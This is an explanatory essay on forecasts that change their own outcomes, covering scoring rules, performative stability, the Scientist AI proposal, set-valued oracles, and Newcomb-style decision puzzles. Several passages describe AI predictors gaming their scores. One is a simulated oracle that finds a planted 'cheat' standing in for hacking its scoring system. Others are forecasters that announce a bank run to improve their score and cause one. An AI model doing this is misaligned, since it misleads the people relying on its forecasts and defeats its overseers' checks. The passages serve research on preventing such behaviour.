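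People may also distort the prices deliberately. Some projects that issue their own digital tokens adopt a proposal if traders expect the token to be worth more with it than without it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer could create this difference without benefiting the other token holders. It concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals.

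### Actions that leave too much open

A forecast for each action avoids predicting the decision maker's response only if the actions are described in enough detail. Hudson describes someone who asks which restaurant they would enjoy most, without saying what they would order. The adviser has to guess the meal, and may influence it. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the food could lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Procrastinate's friend has the same difficulty forecasting the result of "accept", because it depends on whether Procrastinate then writes the review.

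More detail requires more forecasts, since ten yes-or-no decisions in a row make 1,024 possible plans. Hudson shows that a decision maker with two competing advisers can find the best plan in ten comparisons. The decision maker splits the plans into halves, asks what would happen if they went on to choose from each half, and repeats this with the better half. One comparison is enough if another adviser first predicts which plan the decision maker will end up choosing and the two competitors then compare that plan with all the rest.

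These shortcuts make the search manageable by relying again on predictions of behaviour. To forecast the result of choosing one half of the plans, an adviser must predict which plan the decision maker will eventually pick from that half. Hudson's proof can treat this as the best plan in the half because it assumes that the decision maker follows the procedure to the end and that the advisers know the true probabilities. The forecasts would be wrong if the decision maker stopped early or changed their mind.

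### Influence that bypasses the action

Specifying actions in more detail doesn't help when the forecast directly affects the outcome. For example, an adviser might describe a concert so warmly that the listener comes to care more about music. If the adviser is forecasting how much they will enjoy the evening, the description changes both the chance that they go and how much they enjoy it if they do. They may also no longer be choosing by the preferences they had when they asked. The adviser could cause these changes without giving any false probabilities.

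A discouraging forecast can also change the result for someone who has already decided what to do. Suppose an adviser tells a nervous student that studying gives a chance f of passing, and the student then studies and passes with probability 0.72 + 0.2f. If the adviser says 0.5, the true chance is 0.82. The only correct forecast is 0.9, which solves f = 0.72 + 0.2f. Even after specifying the action completely, the adviser still has to find a number that is correct once the student hears it.

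## Forecasts that must stay true after they are announced

An adviser who knows how people will react to every possible forecast can look for one that is still correct after they have reacted. The adviser doesn't have to assume that people will ignore the forecast, obey it or do the opposite. The true chance of an event after the adviser announces the forecast f is R(f). For the student who relaxes at good news, R(f) is 0.9 − 0.4f. A forecast is self-consistent if f = R(f).

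### Where the line crosses the diagonal

A public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), contradicting Morgenstern, who thought the reaction would always make the forecast wrong. In the same year, Herbert Simon applied the argument to election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. In both cases, at least one forecast would come true if announced, as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result.

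Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil line drawn in a square. The horizontal axis shows the announced forecast from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the chance that results. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line for R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Nobody can draw a line between those two points without touching the diagonal, leaving the square or lifting the pencil.

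A jump in the reaction breaks the line. In the epidemic example, the government imposed social distancing only if the forecast was above 1/2. The line therefore runs along the top of the square up to 1/2, then jumps to the bottom without crossing the diagonal.

Critics have objected that Simon treated votes as continuous, although voters come in whole numbers. This hardly matters in a large electorate, because if voters change sides one at a time as the forecast moves, each jump is a single vote and some forecast will be right to within one vote. Jumps matter when many people act on the same threshold, as when doctors all treat patients above a 15 per cent risk. Jordan (1980) found a more serious limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class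 of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that an adviser who chooses forecasts at random can be well calibrated however abruptly people react to them. Suppose the epidemic adviser tosses a coin and announces either 0.50 or 0.51. The government acts only on 0.51, so mass infection follows half the time. The adviser therefore passes a calibration check that groups the two forecasts together. But both forecasts put the chance of mass infection at about a half, even though anyone who knows the government's threshold can tell from the announcement whether it will happen. The paper shows that calibrated forecasts can fail to explain any of the variation in outcomes.

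Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the adviser may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know people's full reaction to the forecast, including how much they believe it. The self-consistent forecast depends on that degree of belief. For the student who relaxes at good news, it is 0.643. If the forecast influences that student only half the time, and habit governs the rest, R(f) becomes 0.76 − 0.2f and the self-consistent forecast is 0.633.

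### When several forecasts would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

R(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

| Announced chance of a run | Chance that results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
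| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

The line crosses the diagonal three times, so the newspaper could correctly announce a chance of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Palacio-Vera's distinction between "hermits" and "trackers" helps to explain when more than one forecast can be correct. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be busy. If everyone is a hermit, the line slopes downwards and, if it is continuous, crosses the diagonal exactly once. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Their line slopes upwards and can cross several times. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster had no idea what would have happened without it.

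Self-consistent forecasts can also differ in how much uncertainty they leave. AI safety researchers have simulated an oracle that predicts a number x between −5 and 5 and loses points equal to its squared error. The outcome varies randomly around an average m(x) with a standard deviation s(x), both of which depend on the prediction. The expected loss is

(x − m(x))² + s(x)².

Two predictions are self-consistent, meaning that each equals the average outcome it produces. Predicting −2 leads to an average of −2 with a standard deviation of 1, for an expected loss of 1. Predicting 4 leads to an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 4, for an expected loss of 16. The oracle can do better by predicting −2.5. The outcome is then always −3, so the prediction is off by 0.5 and the loss is only 0.25.

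The researchers also planted a "cheat" near 2.5, where the loss was zero, to represent an oracle that hacks its scoring system or tricks its users. When the oracle could choose from 101 values, it tried them all, found the cheat and from then on announced only that value. When it could choose only whole numbers, it settled on −2 or −3, each with a loss of 1. Restricting the answers kept it away from the cheat but did not make it choose the self-consistent answer, since it picked −3 in about half of the runs.

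### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

For a forecast of a single event under the Brier score, calculus gives the error exactly. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

f − R(f) = R′(f) × (f − ½),

where R′(f), the slope of the line, is how much the true chance moves per unit of change in the forecast. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the adviser reports exactly one half. This is why Oesterheld and colleagues find that the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent. For the relaxed student, the slope is −0.4 and the best report is 0.611, so the error is −0.4 × 0.111, or about −0.044.

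If the true chance changes by at most L points for each point in the forecast, in either direction, the gap between the announced forecast and the resulting chance is at most L/2. When L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the announced forecast is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it. In simulations, upward-sloping reactions with L up to 0.5 reached these limits. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 0.51 and the true chance moves by half a percentage point for each point in the forecast. The adviser maximises its expected score by announcing that the event is certain, and the event then happens with probability 0.755. The expected score rises only from −0.250 to −0.245, so a tiny gain in score is enough to produce a very misleading forecast.

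The bank example is worse, because an adviser that maximizes only its score will announce a run and probably cause one. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, −0.09, because a rare run and a likely one are equally easy to predict. A dishonest adviser can do better by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 0.946 and the expected score −0.054. Its best announcement on the calm side is about 0.03, with an expected score of −0.078.

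Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reactions. On average, the best-scoring report was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. The reactions were simple and linear, so we can't infer from these figures how large the errors would be with real readers.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers auditing the expert. Suppose the self-consistent chance is 0.6 and the announcement pulls the true chance a quarter of the way towards itself. Without audits, an expert paid by the Brier score announces 0.65. In Chan's model, a moderate expected penalty for misreporting can lower the report to 0.61. Paying a flat salary and relying on audits alone makes 0.6 the expert's best report. But the audits must be more likely to catch larger misreports,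 which assumes that auditors can recognise the right answer. Auditors could subpoena a bank's documents, but Chan does not know how to impose a penalty for misreporting on an AI.

### A repair that works only for two outcomes

A designer can instead change the scoring rule. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and pay the adviser

e^(Kf) × (1/K + y − f),

where K is a large number chosen in advance. This rule is strictly proper, and the error of the best report between 0 and 1 is only R′(f)/K. With K = 40, the adviser to the relaxed student announces 0.636 and the true chance is 0.646. A larger K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

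The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting depends heavily on how likely the event is. With K = 40, the penalty for a small misreport is about 485 million times as large when the true chance is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. An AI trained this way might learn to predict likely events accurately but learn little about predicting unlikely ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

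The rule also rewards some self-consistent forecasts more than others. An honest report of f earns e^(Kf)/K on average, so the bank's adviser would aim for a run forecast near 0.9. If the designer scores the forecast of "no run" instead, the adviser will aim for a run forecast near 0.1. The rule makes the forecast accurate, but the designer's choice of which forecast to score determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

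Even this repair is impossible with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. We can picture the score that an honest adviser expects as the height of a bowl-shaped surface above the possible forecasts. The slope measures what the adviser can gain by influencing the outcome, and the curvature measures what it loses by misreporting. To keep the error small, the designer needs the curvature to be large compared with the slope everywhere.

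With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, and an exponential curve meets this condition. With three, they fill a triangle, and the condition must also hold along the surface's contour lines, which forces every contour to bend tightly. A tightly bent contour can't be long, but a surface that covers the whole triangle must have a long contour somewhere, so no such surface can meet the condition.

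### Taking away the reward for influence

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. An adviser can learn, by fitting the forecast to the world as it is, or steer, by changing the world so that it is easier to predict. When forecasts influence outcomes, proper scoring rules reward both. A forecast is performatively stable if it scores best on the outcomes it has already produced. Those outcomes are treated as fixed, so only learning is rewarded. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for those outcomes is R(f), so a stable forecast f must equal R(f), which makes it self-consistent.

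Developers can look for such a forecast by retraining repeatedly on outcomes produced by the previous forecast, as hospitals do with risk scores. For a single number under squared error, the forecasts are sure to settle if the slope of the reaction always stays below 1 in absolute value. The bank's reaction has a slope above 1 near 0.6, so retraining will never settle there unless it starts at exactly 0.6. If the newspaper starts by announcing 0.5, the next forecast is 0.476, and later ones fall to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the forecasts rise to 0.9.

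No reward now favours a bank run, but the starting forecast determines whether one is likely. Retraining can also lead to the worse answer. One version of the simulated oracle with self-consistent predictions at −2 and 4 averaged past outcomes without accounting for its own influence. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, where the expected loss is 16. In the rest it fell to −5, the lowest value allowed, and stayed there with a loss of 9. It never settled at −2, where the reaction is too steep for retraining to converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data these forecasts produce give no reason to change them even if a much better forecast exists.

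### Scientist AI and the choice of what to announce

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI, which separates prediction from the choice of what to announce. A Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed set of records. A Scaffold, the program code around the Predictor, selects which estimates to release. The researchers set requirements for such a system and argue that it would be safe, but do not build one.

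During training, developers must not reward or select a Predictor according to what happens, or is expected to happen, when people read its answers. For example, they must not test several versions on the public and keep the one with the most accurate published forecasts, because that would favour versions that make events easier to predict. They may still include outcomes that follow an announcement in the records for a later training run, as ordinary evidence about the world.

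The Predictor must also treat an announcement as an intervention. For an event y and background information x, it estimates

Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

the chance of y if the system announces q. This question has one answer for each q, even when several forecasts are self-consistent. An accurate Predictor in the bank example gives 0.1 for an announcement of 0.1, 0.9 for an announcement of 0.9 and 0.946 for an announcement of 1. It doesn't have to prefer any of them.

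The Scaffold then searches for a value of q that equals the Predictor's estimate. If it finds several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If it finds none, it can announce the value with the smallest mismatch. A guardrail also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a bank run, its probability is 0.4 if the system says nothing, and the limit on the increase in log-odds is 0.5. Announcing 0.6 would raise the log-odds by 0.81 and announcing 0.9 by 2.6, so the guardrail blocks both. Announcing 0.1 would lower them, so the system releases that forecast.

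The system has still steered the depositors, because the Scaffold chose its announcement to cut the chance of a run from 0.4 to 0.1. Most people would welcome that result, and auditors can read the rule behind it, but the depositors aren't told that a forecast of 0.9 would have been just as accurate. Whoever specifies the harm also decides whose interests count. If the bank is unsound, a rule that counted the losses of people who leave their money there might lead to a different announcement. Scientist AI moves the power to steer from the trained model, where nobody can inspect it, to written criteria that people can dispute.

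This depends on the Predictor having no preferences of its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent, and a Predictor with preferences could steer the number towards any target without ever being wrong.

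They formalise the absence of preferences as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely before any announcement, swapping them should not change how the Predictor treats them. In the example, left and right mirror each other around zero, so a Predictor with this symmetry that pulls the number towards +10 on one side must pull equally hard towards −10 on the other. It therefore can't herd the number to +10 from everywhere, but it can still herd it to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection is also weaker where the world has fewer such symmetries, and they acknowledge that the requirement would be hard to test from a system's behaviour. They require only the training process to have the symmetry, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break it.

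Their main theorem therefore bounds the probability that training might produce a dangerous Predictor. It is at most C × r, where r is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is how much training can increase that share. They argue that r is tiny for harms that need many coordinated errors. If a harm needed 10,000 independent errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000. Real errors can share a cause. The theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can calculate C or r directly. The argument about rare errors also doesn't help with a choice between true forecasts, because a forecast of 0.9 for the bank run needs no error. That choice depends entirely on the Scaffold's criteria.

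### Announcing a range

A set-valued oracle avoids choosing between self-consistent forecasts by announcing a set of probabilities. The set must contain the probability of the event if the oracle announces nothing, and the probability that would result from announcing the set or any part of it. The oracle announces the smallest set that meets these conditions, called a least fixed point.

Suppose again that a bank run has a chance of 0.4 if the newspaper says nothing, and that the oracle may announce only unbroken ranges. Suppose also that the reaction to a range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single forecasts within it. The oracle builds its answer in steps:

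1. With no announcement the chance is 0.4, so the answer must include 0.4.
2. Announcing 0.4 would lead to a chance of 0.355, so the range grows to 0.355–0.4.
3. Announcing 0.355 would lead to 0.304, so it grows to 0.304–0.4.
4. The lower end keeps falling towards 0.1, where it stops because announcing 0.1 leads to 0.1.

The answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4". Each round can only add to the set, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, even if the reaction jumps. The 1954 proof needed continuity because its solution had to be a single number.

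The oracle has no choice left to exploit, since the rule doesn't favour high or low probabilities, but the designers still have to choose the rule. A rule that starts from silence never reaches the self-consistent forecast of 0.9. A different rule includes every self-consistent forecast from the start and gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The designers must decide whether the oracle should say as little as possible or treat all the possible futures alike.

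The answer also depends heavily on what would happen without an announcement. If the chance of a run would then be 0.59, the oracle's range is 0.1 to 0.59. If a rumour has raised that chance to 0.61, the range is 0.61 to 0.9. Someone who wants an alarming forecast could spread the rumour just before the newspaper asks the oracle.

Small errors about the reaction can have the same effect. Suppose the chance without an announcement is 0.58, so the correct range is 0.1 to 0.58. If the oracle overestimates the reaction to every forecast by half a percentage point, its steps go up instead of down, and it announces 0.58 to 0.91. Such an error would be hard to catch, because people observe only the reaction to what the oracle announced. The fixed rule prevents the oracle from choosing the answer it prefers, but an oracle with a stake in a bank run could still bias its estimates. Like Scientist AI,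 the rule therefore needs a predictor with no stake in the result. Scientist AI's Scaffold could adopt the set-valued rule as one of its audited criteria, though it would have to release a set instead of the single number the present design releases.

A wide range can be correct but of little use. A depositor who would withdraw their money at any risk above 0.2 can't tell from "between 0.1 and 0.4" whether to do so. A range can also leave out information the oracle has. In one example, an oracle forecasts whether a startup will succeed, and the founder reacts to the forecast. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance of success without a forecast is 0.4. If the oracle announces "between 0.1 and 0.9", the uncertainty unsettles the founder and the true chance is about 0.41. The oracle can calculate this figure, but announcing it would make it wrong, because a founder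 who heard "0.41" would have only about a 0.32 chance of success.

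## Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and an adviser who can be predicted

Sometimes another party has already predicted what the decision maker will do and arranged the situation accordingly. The decision maker's action can't change that arrangement, but it is evidence about it. An adviser has to decide whether to use this evidence, and judge whether the predictor also foresaw the advice.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both. She is right about 99 per cent of players who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both.

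A player who conditions on each action expects to win:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A player who treats the choice as an intervention holds the prediction fixed. If the million is already in the box with probability p, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

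### Two meanings of "if you take one box"

Even if the adviser makes a separate forecast for each action, it must still decide what "if you take one box" means. Suppose this player would take one box with probability 0.2 without advice. The chance that the million is there is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206.

| What the adviser calculates | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings after learning what the player took | $990,000 | $11,000 |
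| Effect of making this player take it | $206,000 | $207,000 |
| Effect of making a player with a 50/50 habit take it | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Here the interventional forecasts depend on the player's habits, because the predictor filled the box based on those habits. In the exam example, neither conditional forecast depended on how likely the student was to study. The player's habits influence both the action and the winnings, so they are the kind of common cause that Boeken and colleagues' conditions rule out.

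An adviser trained on the records of past games would forecast $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the average winnings of players who made each choice. If the predictor studied only the player's habits, a player whom the adviser persuades to take one box will win $206,000 on average. If she also foresaw the advice and the player's response to it, the average will be $990,000. The adviser can't tell from the records which of these is the case, because the past players had no adviser.

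### What the rival theories recommend

Evidential decision theorists recommend the action that would be the best news about the world, so they take one box. They point out that people who do this end up much richer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed also considers the evidential theory simpler because it needs no information about causes, according to a review of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

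Causal decision theorists recommend the action with the best effects, so they take both boxes. They say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that one-boxers nearly always choose in a room containing more than $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always choose in one containing $1,000. The difference in wealth therefore comes from the rooms and doesn't show that one-boxers choose more wisely.

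The evidential theory does worse in a blackmail case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest, accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the homeowner will pay, or if it has termites and the homeowner will refuse. Paying is therefore a sign that the house is sound, so the evidential theory recommends it, even though paying does not affect whether the house has termites. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that the evidential theory is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because other theories also recommend taking one box.

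One of these is functional decision theory. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), summarises it as choosing whichever output of one's decision procedure has the best effects across every instance of that procedure. If the predictor's forecast depends on how the player reasons, a player who reasoned differently would have faced a different prediction. The functional theorist therefore takes one box, but refuses to pay the blackmailer, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning.

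Functional decision theory's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. Suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed person who follows the theory would take both boxes, since no change in their reasoning would have changed the prediction. An adviser who uses this theory must therefore know more than the predictor's success rate.

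The theory also requires people to work out what would follow if a mathematical procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a full account of how to do this, or of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's published report on an earlier paper about the theory, argues that the theory is wrong and explains why academic philosophers have been slow to accept it.

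Some evidential theorists think they can reach the causal answer too. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates this with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. The gene can affect the choice to smoke only through the smoker's beliefs and desires, so someone who already knows they like cigarettes gets no further evidence that they have the gene from lighting one. Similarly, an adviser who knew everything about a player that the predictor had used would give the same forecasts on either reading of "if". The forecasts differ when the predictor relied on something the adviser can't observe.

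### Death's appointment book

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death writes his appointment book weeks ahead, using reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city the book names.

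Suppose that Death predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the traveller chooses, and that the traveller's habit is to stay in Damascus 80 per cent of the time. An adviser who assumes that habit calculates the chance that Death is waiting in Damascus as

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Aleppo looks much safer, so the adviser recommends it and forecasts a 0.26 chance of death. The forecast is correct if Death predicted only what the traveller would do without advice. But if Death foresaw the advice and that the traveller would follow it, going to Aleppo carries a 0.9 chance of death.

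If the adviser thinks Death foresaw the advice with probability q, the risk of dying is 0.26 + 0.64q for someone who follows advice to go to Aleppo and 0.74 + 0.16q for someone who follows advice to stay. Aleppo is therefore the better recommendation unless q is 1, when the two risks are equal. An adviser that ignores q will still recommend Aleppo, but it will underestimate the risk of going there by up to 64 percentage points.

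Conditional on either choice, the traveller has a 0.9 risk of meeting Death. A life insurer would need that figure, but it doesn't help him choose because it is the same for both cities. Best responses don't settle the choice either, since Aleppo looks safer if he expects to stay in Damascus, and Damascus looks safer once he expects to go to Aleppo. An adviser could truthfully announce a 0.5 chance that Death is in Damascus, but only if the traveller then chose each city half the time. Any other announcement would send him to one city, where Death would probably be waiting.

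*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) discusses theories on which what someone ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do. The traveller's decision in Death in Damascus is self-frustrating, because expecting to go to a city is a reason to avoid it. If a benefactor instead left a gift wherever he expected the traveller to be, the decision would be self-reinforcing. An adviser could then recommend either city and would probably be right if the benefactor foresaw the advice.

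### Choices that still look best once made

A choice is ratifiable if it still has the best expected effects once the decision maker knows they are making it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem, because someone who expects to take one box believes the million is there and would gain another $1,000 by taking both. In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice for the traveller.

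Choosing a ratifiable option whenever there is one can be very expensive. Spencer and Wells discuss an example by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

| Predicted choice | Shell J | Shell K | Shell L |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only J is ratifiable, because someone who expects to choose K would prefer L, and vice versa. But someone who picks K or L will probably get $9, while someone who insists on a ratifiable choice will probably get $1.

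Skyrms and others instead treat deliberation as a gradual process. The traveller begins by thinking he will stay in Damascus with probability 0.8, so the chance that Death is there is 0.74. Aleppo looks safer, so he becomes less confident that he will stay. When his probability of staying falls to 0.6, the chance that Death is in Damascus is 0.58, and he keeps shifting towards Aleppo. At 0.5, both cities look equally dangerous and he has no reason to shift further.

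Causal theorists disagree about what the traveller should do at that point. The philosopher James Joyce permits either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory tells the traveller only what to believe. Levinstein and Soares object that if the trip costs $1, a traveller who reasons this way will sometimes pay $1 to die in Aleppo. With a perfect predictor and a life worth $1,000, he stops deliberating when he thinks he has a 0.5005 probability of staying. Levinstein and Soares recommend staying, because on the functional theory Death will be in whichever city he chooses and staying is free.

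Armendt defends the causal theory by pointing out that its recommendation depends on what the person believes when choosing. "Go to Aleppo" is correct for a traveller who expects to stay, and stops being correct once he expects to go. It is therefore consistent to change the advice as his beliefs change. But if an adviser gives a causal recommendation only once, it may stop being correct as soon as the traveller accepts it.

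Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can provide advice that doesn't change in this way without rejecting a principle most people find obvious: someone who would prefer A to B whether or not an event occurs should prefer A to B.

### Paying for a coin toss

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide where the traveller goes. Death can predict whether the traveller will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

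Suppose that survival is worth 10, death 0, and the fee 1. If Death's predictions are 90 per cent accurate, choosing either city without the coin yields 1 on average, while buying the toss yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The causal theory still advises against buying it. If Death is in Damascus with probability d, going to Aleppo is worth 10d and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − d). These add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 4 whatever d is. Ahmed regards this as a counterexample to the causal theory.

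Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, replies that the traveller could toss his own coin for free. Lu also doubts that Death could predict a traveller who follows causal decision theory. If Death simulated the traveller's reasoning, the simulation would end in the same tie between the cities, without showing how the traveller breaks it.

Lu then compares two versions of a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements, and the gadget is obviously worth using. In the second, he chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave a scar without helping the kicker, and that people want to buy Death's coin because they confuse these two situations. An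 evidential theorist would still judge the gadget by its results. If the goalkeeper saved 99 per cent of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed but only half of randomised ones, many kickers would use the gadget despite the scar.

A blog reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, separates the cases by what Death can predict. For the scores below, Death never errs about anything he can predict, and survival and the fee have the same values as before.

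| What Death can predict besides a deliberate choice | Average for causal theorist | Average for evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the traveller breaks a tie | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the traveller breaks a tie | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the third case favours the evidential theory. The post argues that even there, a causal theorist should not settle for indecision, because Death can foresee how it will end. But buying the toss isn't a stable choice either. A traveller who is sure he will buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would do better to pick one and save the fee. The post concludes that the causal theory may have no answer in this case, though buying the toss is the best of the unstable choices.

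Random choice gives forecasters a reason to be honest about every action, but here it protects the traveller by making him hard to predict. An adviser whom Death did not foresee can protect him better by sending him against his habit, which cuts his risk of death to 0.26, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

### What a better-informed friend would say

Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem has no back, and a friend of the player can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will want the player to take both boxes. The player knows this without hearing from her, and causal theorists think that is reason enough to take both. An evidential theorist would also take both boxes if told what was inside, because the choice would then give no further evidence about the contents.

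Evidential theorists may therefore have a reason not to listen. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) illustrates this in a short play about a professor, Evidentia, and a visitor, Neutra. A week ago, a device predicted whether Evidentia would give Neutra an electric shock today. If it predicted a shock, it left Neutra alone; otherwise, it gave her twenty shocks at once. Neutra remembers what happened, but Evidentia does not know.

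Evidentia wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible. She reasons that the total will almost certainly be one if she gives the shock and twenty if she refrains. Neutra has the same goal and more information, and she asks Evidentia to refrain. When Neutra tries to reveal what happened, Evidentia covers her ears, because learning either outcome would persuade her not to give the shock, and the device would have predicted that and given Neutra twenty.

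The roles then reverse when it turns out that the device had predicted Neutra's behaviour and had spared or shocked Evidentia accordingly. Evidentia agrees that Neutra ought to shock her, given what Neutra knows, but hopes she won't. On the evidential theory, therefore, an adviser and the person they advise can share a goal and accept each other's reasoning, yet want different actions because they know different things.

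Elga does not present this as a refutation. The play also features a causal theorist who keeps touching sockets that shock almost everyone who touches them, and his reasons have the same structure as the argument for taking both boxes. Most people find both professors absurd, but Elga thinks at least one reaction must be mistaken. He also thinks defenders of either theory should explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

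The advice can also depend on when the friend speaks. Elga notes that causal theorists can accept that there is a benefit to becoming the sort of person such devices reward. A causal theorist could therefore advise the player to become someone who takes one box before the predictor visits, but would advise taking both afterward. If the predictor foresees that the player plans to follow the later advice, the player will usually find the opaque box empty.

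The advice a better-informed friend would give is also a poor guide when the player doesn't know what the friend has seen. In another of Spencer and Wells's examples, an envelope contains $40 and two boxes together contain $100. If a reliable predictor expected the player to take one of the boxes, the other contains the $100. If she expected the player to take the envelope, each box contains $50. A friend who could see inside would never recommend the envelope, because at least one box always contains more than $40. But a player without such a friend will probably get nothing by taking a box, and Spencer and Wells think the player should take the envelope.

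In their everyday version, a commuter can take a ferry or one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. Since commuters think alike, whichever highway the commuter chooses is probably the congested one. A friend watching the traffic cameras would always recommend a highway, but a friend who knows only what the commuter knows should recommend the ferry.

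Spencer and Wells still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They think a person should choose the action that is actually best if they can know which one it is and would still know it after deciding. The player knows that the two boxes together contain more money than one, and deciding to take both gives no reason to doubt this. The commuter knows that one of the highways is fastest, but deciding on either is a reason to think it isn't the fastest.

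### Whether a forecast covers actions nobody takes

Suppose an oracle that is never wrong tells the traveller, "You will die tomorrow." If the prediction is true whichever city he chooses, he has no reason to leave Damascus. If it is true only of the city he will actually choose, the other may be safe.

Members of an AI safety forum disagreed about how to interpret such forecasts. One pointed out that the oracle can predict which action the person will take, so its forecast need not be true of the other actions. Another thought such a forecast would be hard to use. If the traveller knew that "you will die" was true only of Damascus, he could go to Aleppo and prove the oracle wrong. But if he didn't know which actions the forecast covered, he couldn't use it to compare the cities.

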